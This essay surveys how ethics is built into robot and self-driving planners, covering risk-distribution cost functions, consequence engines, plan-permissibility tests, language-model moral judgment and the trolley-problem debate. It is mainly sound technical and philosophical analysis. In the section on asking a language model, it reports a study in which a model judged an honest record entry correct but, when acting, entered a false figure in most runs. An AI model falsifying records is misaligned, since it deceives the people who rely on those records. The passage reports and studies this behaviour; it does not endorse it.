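$$w_B \sum_i \Big(\frac{1}{n} - r_i\Big) R_i$$

With ten road users, 1/n is 0.1. Suppose a cyclist who ran a red light has r = 0.5 and already bears the highest risk. Raising that risk from 0.01 to 0.02 changes these two terms by −0.004 at a weight of 1. The equality term rises by 0.002 because the cyclist's risk is now further from everyone else's. The worst-off term doesn't change if only the probability of the collision has gone up. The total cost falls by 0.002, so the planner would choose the trajectory that is more dangerous to the cyclist, although nobody gains from it.

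Geisslinger and colleagues plainly did not intend this, since they gave J_R the same weight as J_B so that the planner would never choose a path that raises a responsible person's risk without any benefit. Dividing J_R by n as well would achieve their aim, because each person's factor would then be (1 − r_i)/n, which is always positive. The division matters most in heavy traffic. Without it, and with 30 road users and no equality term, the factor turns negative once r exceeds 0.033, which a lorry might do through its mass alone.

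This mistake is easy to make and to fix. The mistake itself bothers me more than how hard it is to see in the formula.

 The team's simulations could not have exposed it either, because they left out the responsibility term.

### When equality leaves someone worse off

The equality term has a stranger effect, which is not due to a mistake. In this example, a car has to pass a cyclist and a pedestrian, and its path cost includes only the terms for total risk and equality, each with a weight of 1. Trajectory A passes close to the cyclist and stays well clear of the pedestrian. Trajectory B runs between the two. Trajectory C passes the cyclist as closely as A does, then swings out towards the pedestrian.

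| Trajectory | Risk to cyclist | Risk to pedestrian | J_B | J_E | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| B | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |

The planner picks B, although the total risk is 0.012 instead of 0.010. Many people would accept that, since the cyclist no longer bears all the danger and the total is only slightly higher. But the planner also ranks C above A. If a parked van blocks B, for example, the car will swing towards the pedestrian. The cyclist is no safer, and the pedestrian is put in danger to make their risks more equal. Even a trajectory with a risk of 0.014 for each would beat A, although it would be worse for both.

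Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. If equality is good in itself, then making the better-off worse off is an improvement in at least one respect, even when it helps nobody, and critics of equality find that absurd. Defenders can reply that equality is one value among several, so levelling down may be better in one respect and still worse overall. That reply is reasonable as philosophy, but a planner acts only on the overall cost, and at equal weights that cost leads it to choose C.

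Adjusting the weights can prevent this. Raising the lowest risk by a small amount δ adds w_B δ/n to the cost through the average and removes 2w_E δ/n through the equality term. The planner therefore levels down only if w_E is more than half of w_B, whatever the number of road users. With w_B = 1 and w_E = 0.4, A costs 0.009, B 0.006 and C 0.010, so B still has the lowest cost and C has the highest. The Munich team used equal weights in its tests, which put w_E at twice the threshold.

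Another remedy is to discard dominated trajectories before calculating any costs. A trajectory is dominated if another is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. The comparison would have to include travel time, or the filter would discard every trajectory in which the robot takes a little risk to make progress.

The engineer could instead replace equality with priority, which gives extra weight to reducing the risks of those who bear the most and no weight to the gap itself. Adding up the squares of the risks does this. In units of 0.0001, A scores 1.00, B 0.72 and C 2.00. B still has the lowest score, and C can never score better than A, because raising anyone's risk raises the sum.

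Cases like C are probably rare when the planner has many candidate paths, which is another possible defense of the equality term. However, they arise whenever the car cannot lower one person's high risk but can still change another's. I expect this to happen on narrow streets.

### Ethical, selfish and standard planners

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others built by hand to be dangerous. The ethical planner used their cost function. The selfish planner minimised only the risk to its own car, which buyers have a personal incentive to want. The standard planner ignored risk.

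The team looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most of the other values were close to zero. Both planners that considered risk did better for everyone than the standard planner. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner significantly lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the risk to its own car was similar or slightly higher. The team judged that the vulnerable gained more than the car lost, but gave no percentages for the differences. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than anyone else, because a collision injures them more.

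These risks come from the same formulas that the ethical planner minimises, so its good score is unsurprising. The result is weaker for injuries in simulated crashes, which are a more independent check. The ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to other road users as a whole. The team attributed the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The simulated traffic also never reacted to the car.

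The results above all come from simulation. In February, TUM (2023) announced that the software would next be tested on roads in the university's research vehicle, EDGAR. A delivery robot has no passengers, so a selfish version would protect only the robot itself, and the harm model does not count damage to machines. The question is then how to divide risk among the patient, the nurse and the visitor.

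### Learning to keep risk low

The Munich planner calculates its ethical cost every time it chooses. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, moved the calculation into training. Their system, EthicAR, uses reinforcement learning, as the queue planner of Eirale and colleagues did. It earns rewards for progress and a steady speed, and it must keep an ethical cost below a limit η. The cost has the Munich terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off, but no responsibility term. The training solves

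$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \geq 0}\;\big[\text{reward}(\pi) - \lambda\,(\text{cost}(\pi) - \eta)\big]$$

where π is the way of driving that the program learns. The multiplier λ acts as a weight on ethics, and the training adjusts it automatically, raising it while the cost is above the limit. The engineer chooses the limit instead of this weight, but still has to weight the three principles against each other. The equality formula is the same as in Munich, so levelling down remains possible.

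A program that learns from typical driving rarely encounters dangerous moments, so Li and Okhrin made theirs revisit the instructive moments more often. They trained it on 1,300 recorded scenarios from Waymo, the automated-car company, and tested it in simulation on 75 others. They trained a selfish version with a cost that covered only its own car's risk.

| Cost limit | Own risk, selfish | Own risk, ethical | Others' risk, selfish | Others' risk, ethical |
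|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.099 |

A standard version with no ethical cost had an average risk of 0.082 for its own car and 0.398 for others. Even the selfish version was much safer for others than the standard one, presumably because a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also protects other people. The ethical version was better for others at all three limits and better for its own car at two of them. Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving benefits the driver too. The results are only suggestive, because the best average risk for others, 0.071, had a spread of 0.074.

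In one scenario, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with a traffic jam in the opposite lane. The standard version tried to squeeze past. EthicAR stayed behind, although its cost function gives cyclists no special priority.

For comparison, Li and Okhrin also tested simpler programs, including one without the memory component that lets EthicAR use past observations. At every limit, this program was more dangerous to others when trained with the ethical cost than with the selfish cost (0.213 against 0.158 at the strictest). A planner that calculates costs as it drives will pick the candidate that scores best, but a program that learns from costs may not learn the intended behavior, so reading its cost function is not enough to know how it will drive.

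The tests also gave the planner an advantage that no real car has. The researchers calculated the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from the paths these people actually took in the recordings, with random noise added.

### Whose estimate of the risk

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that risk depends on whose perspective the planner takes, and that earlier planners used only the automated car's. For example, when an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead, it may have data showing that there is enough room, but the other driver does not.

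The planner estimates two risks for each encounter, one from the car's perspective and one from the other road user's. The second depends on how uncertain that person would be about what the car will do next. An egoistic planner minimises the first risk, an altruistic planner minimises the second, and a collective planner minimises the average of the two.

The simulations covered 683 scenarios, most of them at T-junctions and the rest on merging lanes and a US motorway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The car made nearly as much progress with the collective planner, averaging about 52 m at the T-junctions with either one. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put the car at much greater risk than the collective planner did, without consistently making others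 much safer.

The collective planner also drove differently depending on how well other drivers could predict the car's motion. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when they could do so well, and slowed down to take a larger gap further back when they could not.

Tolksdorf and colleagues write that the Munich planner overlooks differences in uncertainty and in how badly a collision would injure each party. They seem to be right about uncertainty but wrong about injury, because the Munich harm formula depends on mass. In the earlier example, it gave the cyclist almost 17 times the car's change in velocity.

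The new planner's weak point is the other person's uncertainty about what the car will do, which the researchers had to assume. Hardly any models exist of how predictable a car looks from outside, so they took the car's own prediction of its movement and scaled the uncertainty to a low, moderate or high level, the same for everybody in the scene. It is also debatable whether the planner reduces danger or worry. A driver who hasn't noticed the car beside them may swerve into it, so their uncertainty can be a real danger. But the simulated drivers kept to their paths whatever the car did, so the 8.4% to 22.3% reduction is in estimated risk and does not show that fewer people would be hit.

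## Robots that reason explicitly about right and wrong

The planners for corridors and roads add a cost only for disturbance or danger that the robot or car itself causes. If a visitor with a camera is walking backwards towards an open stairwell, none of these costs would make the robot leave its route to block the way. A social cost would even discourage it from doing so, because it penalises driving close to people and making them swerve.

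A separate moral step can supply the missing reason. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveyed the few systems that had one. Usually, the ordinary controller proposes some actions, a second program gathers evidence about what each would do, and a third uses that evidence to rank or veto them. Most of the systems could not add actions of their own, which matters a good deal if the controller does not propose the right one.

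### A robot that simulates ten seconds ahead

Winfield, Blum and Liu built the best-known example, a simulator they call a consequence engine, which the robot uses while it drives (*Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014). Every half second, the engine starts from the current positions of the robot and anybody nearby and simulates about 30 possible actions for ten seconds each. It scores how each action would turn out for the robot and for the others.

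The team explained the scoring with a simplified case in which a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four options. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
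| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

Under the moral rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous to the human, which here means turning right and bumping into her.

A robot that followed the rule literally would be a poor hospital porter. With finely graded scores, a person is almost never *equally* safe under every action, so the second branch would run nearly all the time and the robot would keep changing its route to spare people tiny dangers. The working version avoided this by using two formulas. One drew the robot towards its goal, and a stronger one drew it towards a person, but only when the simulation showed imminent danger.

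The team ran the experiments with small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 2.2 m by 1.8 m with a virtual hole 60 cm square. A second e-puck, which could not sense the hole, stood in for the human. In every run, the first robot left its route and drove into the second robot's path. This triggered the second robot's obstacle avoidance, which turned it away from the hole. The first robot then continued to its goal.

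The robot's simulator ran on a laptop, a tracking system supplied everyone's position, and the researchers had told the robot where the hole was. The engine also assumed that the "human" would keep going in a straight line. These are reasonable simplifications for a proof of principle, but a real stairwell robot would have to find the stairs, notice the visitor and guess where he was going before it could apply the moral rule.

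### Two people in danger

The team then added a second stand-in for a human, heading for the same hole from an equal distance. Winfield's own account, *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014), reports that in 33 runs the robot rescued one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

The 14 failures are odd because the robot had time to save one of the two. On the videos, Winfield saw it start towards one, detect the other, change course and lose the seconds it needed, which he calls dithering. The engine stores nothing between updates, so it compared the two rescues afresh every half second. When they scored almost the same, a slight movement or a little noise could reverse their ranking. Noise also explains many of the successes. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and the robot was well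 on its way before the second appeared.

Winfield and his colleagues considered adding a rule about whom to save but decided against it because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose such a rule. That is a respectable reason for not ranking people, but the robot only needed to stop reconsidering its choice. If it had tossed a coin once and kept to the result, it would probably have saved somebody in most of the 14 runs without ranking anyone. Adding a small path cost for changing course would probably have had the same effect.

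A later version, described in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), came close to this. It added a separate "ethical layer" to a humanoid robot, and a second humanoid played the human. The layer gives each option one desirability score and enforces the best option only if it beats the next best by at least 0.2, so that small fluctuations don't make the robot switch. With two people to rescue, however, two equally good rescues would score within 0.2 of each other, so the layer, as described, would enforce neither. Requiring a new option to beat the action already under way by a margin would be safer. The four experiments had only one "human", so the problem never came up.

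### Judging a whole plan

Winfield built a robot that attends to consequences because, as he writes in Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build in duties or virtues. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, three computer scientists at the University of Freiburg, showed in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that some duties can at least be written down. They define tests that take a finished plan and return "permissible" or "impermissible".

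What goes in is a description of the starting situation, the goal, the available actions and any events that will happen by themselves. Somebody must also give each action and each fact a moral value, which is negative if it is bad. The tests then apply different principles to the same description. Two of them are:

- **Do no harm.** For every bad fact in the final situation, that fact must remain even if the robot skips any combination of its own actions. In other words, the plan must not have brought about any harm that doing less would have avoided.
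- **Double effect.** No action may be bad in itself. The goal must include something good and nothing bad, no bad fact may be a means to the goal, and the final situation must have a positive total value.

Suppose a household robot has to bring a grandmother her medicine at night. Its two-step plan is to drive down the hall, which will wake a sleeping child, and then hand over the medicine. The delivered medicine is worth +5, the woken child −1, and everything else 0.

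The plan fails the do-no-harm test because the child ends up awake and would have stayed asleep if the robot had skipped the drive. The medicine is worth five times as much, but this test never weighs harms against benefits.

The same plan passes the test of double effect. Driving and handing over the medicine are neutral actions, and the goal is good. The test checks whether waking the child is a means to that goal by removing the waking from the drive's effects and replaying the plan. The medicine still arrives, so the waking is only a side effect. The effects total 5 − 1 = 4, which is positive.

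Now suppose the robot sounds a buzzer to wake the child, who then fetches the medicine. The total is still 4. If the test deletes the waking, the child sleeps on and no medicine arrives. The waking is therefore a means, so the plan is forbidden under double effect. A cost function that adds up the final facts gives both plans the same total, just as counting deaths gives the same total for the switch and the footbridge.

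The do-no-harm test also has a loophole. It checks only the final situation, so a plan passes if the robot wakes the child and then plays a lullaby until she falls asleep again. Lindner and his colleagues knew about this and suggest that the modeller add a fact, such as "the child was woken", that stays true permanently, but this works only if someone remembers to add it.

### Why checking for harm is hard

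A two-step plan has three shorter versions, which skip the first step, the second or both. A plan of n steps has 2ⁿ − 1 shorter versions, or about a million for 20 steps and about a trillion for 40.

Checking what happens when the robot skips one step at a time can fail to show that it caused a harm. Suppose the robot both runs its vacuum past the child's door and drops a pan, and either noise alone would wake her. If the robot skips only one of these steps, the other still wakes her, so neither appears to be the cause. Only skipping both shows that the robot woke her.

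Lindner and colleagues prove that the do-no-harm check is co-NP-complete. "Co-NP" means that a verdict of "impermissible" always has a short proof, which consists of listing steps to skip and replaying the plan without them to show that the harm disappears. A verdict of "permissible" generally has no such shortcut, because it means that no combination of skipped steps would have avoided the harm. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in this class. The proof translates a well-known kind of logic puzzle into robot plans, with one skippable action for each true-or-false variable, so that the harm is avoidable exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could check every plan quickly could therefore solve all these puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a program exists.

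This result concerns worst cases. A robot fetching medicine would get its answer at once, but the result rules out a general guarantee that the check will finish in time. Double effect is equally hard, because of the test for means. The utilitarian test, which requires the best final situation that any plan could reach, is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard and probably harder. Only the purely deontological test, that no action in the plan is bad in itself, is always fast, because the program just reads a label on each action that records a moral judgment someone has already made.

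### A vacuum cleaner for insect lovers

*LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) proposes a robot vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds. Its moral step is a short decision tree that checks whether something is in the robot's path, whether it is an animal and, if so, how big it is. The robot can carry on as usual if the animal is too large to be sucked up, such as a cat, but it stops for a ladybird and, if necessary, tells the user. The paper presents the design and announces a student project to build a prototype.

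The question about the animal is mainly what makes the task difficult. Bendel wants to combine colour sensors, a check for the pattern of dots and image recognition of the whole insect, because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. Even with a sound moral rule, the robot would leave pizza on the floor if it mistook it for a ladybird, and would kill a ladybird it failed to recognise.

Bendel also annotates the branches of the tree with reasons, some moral and others about cost or safe operation. The annotations help developers justify the design, and a manufacturer could print them in the manual. But the robot does not use them to decide what to do. It stops when it detects a small animal, and would still do so if someone deleted every annotation. LADYBIRD is therefore a borderline case of explicit moral reasoning, because its stated reasons are written for people. A planner that put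 a prohibitive cost on any cell containing a ladybird would behave the same way.

The decision tree also reflects a moral preference, since it protects ladybirds but not spiders, which some owners buy a vacuum cleaner to get rid of. Bendel accepts this, arguing that a robot in a private home can follow its owner's morality and that manufacturers can sell different versions to different customers. That seems fine for spiders in a flat, but a hospital corridor has no single owner whose morality everyone there has agreed to.

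### Asking a language model

An engineer can describe a situation to a language model in words and ask whether the robot should go ahead, without building a tree or a table of moral values for every fact. The systems that choose polite paths from camera images already do something like this for etiquette. To judge moral questions, the model would have to give the same verdict when only the wording changes, but a different one when a small difference in wording alters what is happening.

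*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tests the second demand. The researchers took 30 short moral scenarios and changed their meaning by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". In another scenario, someone always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People gave this an average moral rating of 2.56. When the debts came before food for the person's children, the average fell to −0.32. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the first version 3.7 and the second 3.81. It seems to have responded to the virtuous-sounding part about debts and overlooked the children's need for food. This is a serious error, though it is only one of the 30 items.

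*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer to the first demand. Each scenario has two versions with the same facts in the same order. In one, the model judges what a third person should do, and in the other, it takes that person's place and acts. In one scenario, a release coordinator can enter either an honest figure in a record or a false one of twenty-nine minutes. The model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, consistently judged that the honest entry was right, but when it had to act, it entered the false figure in 20 of 32 runs. A robot would avoid that particular failure if it used a model like this only to judge actions and another program to choose them, but not if the same model did both.

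Neither experiment involved a robot, and both models are small, so current large models may well do better. But the problem is likely to be worse on a robot, because another program turns the camera image into text and nobody edits the wording. That program might describe the same scene as "a man in a chair" one second and "a patient resting" the next. Some instability would appear even without rewording, since these models can answer the same question differently on two occasions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly separates the two sources of instability. It runs each original scenario three times, takes the most common verdict as the baseline, and only then changes details such as the weather.

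Tests whose scenarios involve robots are now appearing. *RobotValues* (2026) concerns household robots whose users' values conflict, and screens its scenarios for everyday situations in which a robot could perceive and do what the options require. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses forced choices instead. In one, a companion robot has time for a single ten-minute session of emotional support before it shuts down for the night. It must choose between a younger and an older member of the family, because the format excludes the obvious option of giving each five minutes.

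### How much of this is a path cost

A planner could have produced the table for the hole. If each action's cost is the danger to the robot plus w times the danger to the human, turning right costs 4 + 4w, and standing still or turning left costs 10w. When w is above two-thirds, turning right has the lowest cost, so a robot that minimizes this weighted sum would perform the rescue without a moral rule.

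The robot in the arena worked in much the same way. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, report that the robot scored each action by a weighted sum of progress towards the goal, danger to itself, danger to the others and closeness to them, then took the action with the highest score. This is equivalent to reversing the signs and choosing the action with the lowest cost.

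*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) sketches a household robot that would maximise human well-being by utilitarian standards. The robot would estimate from vital signs and household hazards how each action might affect the user's health. Before mopping the kitchen, for example, it might ask whether anyone will be walking through in the next twenty minutes. It would then pass these estimates to a Markov decision process, a standard planning method that picks the action with the best expected total reward in each situation. A reward is a cost with the sign changed, so the Utilibot starts from a moral theory but handles ethics in the same way as a robot with ethics in its path costs. All of its ethics is in the objective it maximises, with no separate moral step.

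That makes the choice of numbers very important. On Cloos's scale, death is −1,000 and ideal vital signs are +1,000, and he suggests, only as an illustration, that a fever of 104°F (40°C) might be −800. Taken at face value, these figures make an 89% chance of death with an 11% chance of perfect health worth −780, so the robot would choose that gamble over the certainty of a fever. Each number looks plausible until someone works out what it would lead the robot to do, and the same is true of the weight in the hospital corridor.

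*Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project at Freiburg, combined the two approaches. It added a weighted moral penalty to A* search, much as Eirale and colleagues later added one for cutting a queue. The penalty counts the avoidable harms the plan has caused so far. It steers the search towards harmless plans but does not rule out harmful ones, so the program also runs the full do-no-harm test on each plan that reaches the goal and keeps searching if the plan fails.

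Three differences remain despite this mixing, though each is less clear-cut than it first looks. One is the prediction of effects on other people. The Munich planner and the controller of Trepella and colleagues both predict how the robot will affect those around it. The consequence engine also predicts what will happen to somebody if the robot leaves them alone. Without that prediction, no weight, however large, would produce a rescue. But the engine can predict only what its simulator can model. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulating movements provides little information about risks to a person's autonomy, or about privacy within a family.

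Robots that reason explicitly also use stated principles. An engineer could add a penalty for using someone as a means, which would give the two medicine plans different costs. But to know when to apply the penalty, the planner would have to remove the waking, replay the plan and check whether the medicine still arrived. It would still need the moral reasoning to set the cost. A stated principle also supplies an explanation. The double-effect program can report that a plan is impermissible because a harm served as a means, whereas a planner can report only that one total was lower than another. Dennis and Fisher remark that people put up with a satnav that takes strange routes without explanation, but are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy and cannot tell them why.

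Winfield stresses in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) that the consequence engine acts as a veto, which specifies "what not to do". A limit on risk, like the one in the Munich planner, is also a veto, and Dennis and colleagues note that suitable weights can reproduce the effect. A strict veto can leave the robot with no permissible plan, whereas a planner that compares costs always returns one. For example, Lindner and his colleagues include a principle modelled on Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids both causing harm and failing to prevent it, and it permits no plan in either the switch case or the footbridge case.

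Keeping the veto in a separate program lets engineers check that program by itself. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the consequence engine so that it first keeps the actions that are best for humans and then, among those, the ones that are best for the robot. They used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible execution of a program, to prove that the engine never selects an action that leaves a human in the hole unless every other action would do the same.

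They also simulated the two-person rescue on a five-by-five grid. One of the humans fell into the hole with a probability of about 72%. The moral step worked as intended, but before anyone was in danger, the robot had moved to the safe square nearest its goal, which put the hole between it and the person it would need to reach.

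## Whether trolley cases bear on what robots do

On the five-by-five grid, where the robot chose to wait mattered at least as much as its moral rule. Many engineers and philosophers think driving works the same way, and that trolley cases, in which the outcomes are known and every option causes harm, are the wrong thing to study. They have several reasons, some much better than others.

### How often a car would face one

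The simplest objection is that trolley-style choices hardly ever come up. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, raised it in *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (Robohub, 2015). Most crashes happen because people speed, text, or drive drunk or tired. A car that avoids these mistakes should seldom have to choose among victims, and when it does, it can often brake in time to reduce the harm.

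*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) summarises an argument by the philosopher Himmelreich. A car moving slowly enough to choose between victims can probably avoid hitting either, while a car moving too fast to avoid them probably lacks the control to choose. A trolley case can therefore occur only in the narrow range where a car is moving too fast to avoid a collision but still has enough control to choose whom it hits.

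That range is even narrower for service robots. A robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² stops within half a metre, whereas a car moving at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m. Stopping can cause harm, for example if a porter is pushing a bed close behind the robot, but a hospital could use a robot for years without such a case.

Even if trolley cases are rare, they could add up over all the miles people drive. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If one trolley case occurred every 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one every million years on average. For comparison, Roff's *The folly of trolleys* (2018) puts road deaths in the United States alone at over 30,000 a year.

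The rate of one in 12 billion is an illustration, not a measurement. Crash records would not easily supply a better one, because they show whom a car hit but seldom which other paths it could have taken. They can still show what went wrong. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) describes how a self-driving vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle in the street. The software had apparently switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Nothing in that account resembles a choice between victims.

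Keeling points out that even if trolley cases never happen, calling them irrelevant assumes that a case matters only if cars will actually meet it. He rejects that assumption with an example from physics. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law predicts fairly well how real gases behave. Similarly, an idealised moral case may show which features of an action matter, and those features can turn up in ordinary driving.

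The comparison is helpful up to a point. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, but nobody can measure how far a moral verdict about certain death departs from the right verdict about a small risk.

### Certain deaths and small risks

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, whose 2016 paper Keeling quotes, think this departure is large, and call reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) describes a car that has to work with probabilities instead. It might have to decide whether to change lanes when it estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear.

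Keeling replies by splitting the decision into two parts. On the standard theory of choice under risk, the car should pick the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_{i} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Each ω_i is a way the world might be, such as the pedestrian stepping out or not stepping out. The car's confidence in ω_i is cr(ω_i), and u(x_i) is the moral value of the action's outcome in that case. Trolley cases concern u, which somebody has to settle before the car can multiply it by cr, but they don't help determine cr. The Munich planner has the same structure, with the probability of a collision in place of cr and harm in place of u.

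Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, denies that the moral question can be separated so neatly from the question of risk. She borrows an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried, in which a city is deciding whether to build a stadium and construction carries a small risk of killing a worker. The question the planners face is how much to spend on safety equipment, not how many lives a season of sport is worth, and the risk is part of that moral question from the start.

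Goodall reports two official figures that can be used to test this. The US Department of Transportation recommended valuing the prevention of one death at $9.4 million and an hour of one person's travel time at $13.30. Under the formula above, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone then costs $9.40, or about 42 minutes of travel. Many people would accept that trade without much thought. But the same figures make one certain death cheaper than a 43-minute delay for each of a million drivers, so a planner that used them would run over a known person to prevent those delays.

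Goodall warns against using the $9.4 million figure this way. It is meant for ranking safety improvements and doesn't entitle anyone to kill a person in exchange for paying that amount. He suggests that the cost of a risk should rise more than proportionally with the probability of death.

This supports Davnall, because a certain death is more than a large number of small risks. It also supports the use of trolley cases, because an engineer who considered only one-in-a-million risks would see nothing wrong with the two figures. The engineer would find the problem only by asking what the figures imply when someone is certain to die.

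### Deciding before the danger

Roff's main complaint is that a trolley case contains one decision, while driving involves thousands. She expects automated cars to use a partially observable Markov decision process, which is the Utilibot's planning method adapted for a robot that can't be sure what state the world is in. The car repeatedly acts, observes what happens and updates its probabilities about its surroundings, rather than making a single choice between two known outcomes.

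A program that learns from rewards would also need hundreds or thousands of simulated trolley cases to train on, and somebody would have to decide beforehand which outcome earns the reward. Roff concludes that the mathematics can't help anyone who doesn't already know the right answer.

The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers draws a practical lesson from the same fact in *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a published discussion among three engineers and a lawyer. Learner drivers learn to slow down when they enter a narrow street where something might appear suddenly, rather than practising how to choose the lesser evil. Kuipers calls such moments "upstream decision points".

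Suppose a child steps out at a corner, 10 m ahead of a car that takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s². If the car is travelling at 13 m/s (47 km/h), it hits the child at over 8 m/s, but if it is travelling at 8 m/s, it stops with more than 3 m to spare. Choosing the lower speed at the corner therefore protects the child more than any reasoning in the last half second could.

But driving at 8 m/s instead of 13 m/s adds almost five seconds to every 100 m of narrow street, including all the streets where no child appears. To decide whether the delay is worth it, the planner needs a number for how bad the collision would be. A sequence of small decisions therefore still requires valuing outcomes, and Roff herself wants engineers to be open about the values they put in. It does remove some of the need to rank victims, because if hitting anyone is bad enough, the car slows down regardless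 of who might be round the corner.

### Braking in a straight line

Davnall thinks that even a car in an emergency faces no dilemma, because it should simply brake. She considers a well-maintained car that will hit something other than a vehicle whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves while braking. She quotes a Google engineer who said the answer is almost always to "slam on the brakes".

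The reason is that braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. They combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, with the total grip as the hypotenuse. If the tyres can deliver 8 m/s² in total and the swerve takes 6, only about 5.3 is left for braking. A car at 15 m/s with 10 m to go would hit an obstacle at about 8 m/s if it braked in a straight line, but would hit one it swerved into at about 11 m/s. Swerving might also make the car slide out of control and hit something else. Davnall adds that the car's sensors are unlikely to give it enough information to know that a swerve would be worth these risks.

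Davnall's conclusion that braking is better than swerving is convincing when equal numbers of people are at risk. It is less obvious if five people are ahead and one is to the side. Suppose braking leads to a slower impact that does harm of 0.3 to each of the five, and swerving leads to a faster one that does harm of 0.5 to the one. The total risk is then 1.5 for braking and 0.5 for swerving, so braking is better only if the danger of losing control adds more than 1.0 to the risk of swerving. It might on a crowded pavement, but probably not beside an empty field. Davnall also limits her solution to cases with a single vehicle, which excludes a case Keeling mentions where a bus veers into the car's lane on a bridge and the car can only hit the bus or the side of the bridge.

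Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends a similar rule on moral grounds. He argues that a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. He bases this on how moral and legal responsibilities are divided among those involved, and he holds it even if one should divert the trolley from five people to one. If he is right, the car should stay in its lane even where swerving would lower the total risk, as it did for the five people and the one.

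A rule to brake and stay in lane is still an answer to the trolley question, because any harm falls on whoever is in front of the vehicle. It may be the best answer available, and its predictability is a major advantage, but it needs a defense, which Lawlor offers.

### What the cases crowd out

By the end of 2014, the question Smith heard most often from journalists, regulators and academics was whom a car should kill. A working group he belonged to briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to fully automated cars. He thought it much more important to ask how safe the cars must be before companies may sell them.

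Others have made the same complaint. Philip Koopman, an engineer who took part in the discussion with Kuipers, says the trolley problem has drawn attention away from who should decide on deployment, and how. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) argues that because people overestimate vivid dangers, talk of cars that pick victims could frighten them away from a technology that might be safer than ordinary driving. Himmelreich thinks the hard questions are in mundane situations, such as how a car should approach a crosswalk, and that extreme cases distract from them. Singh's *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) finds moral quandaries of little use to research on responsible machines.

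Goodall noticed that because trolley cases are easy to mock, critics can use them to dismiss the whole subject of ethics in automated driving.

This complaint is about how people spend their time, and much of the evidence for it is anecdotal. Even if it is correct, it doesn't make trolley cases irrelevant. A hospital committee might spend a whole meeting on the tunnel problem and never ask how close the robot should pass to patients. That would be a poor use of the meeting, but it wouldn't make the tunnel problem any less sound.

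### Testing a principle

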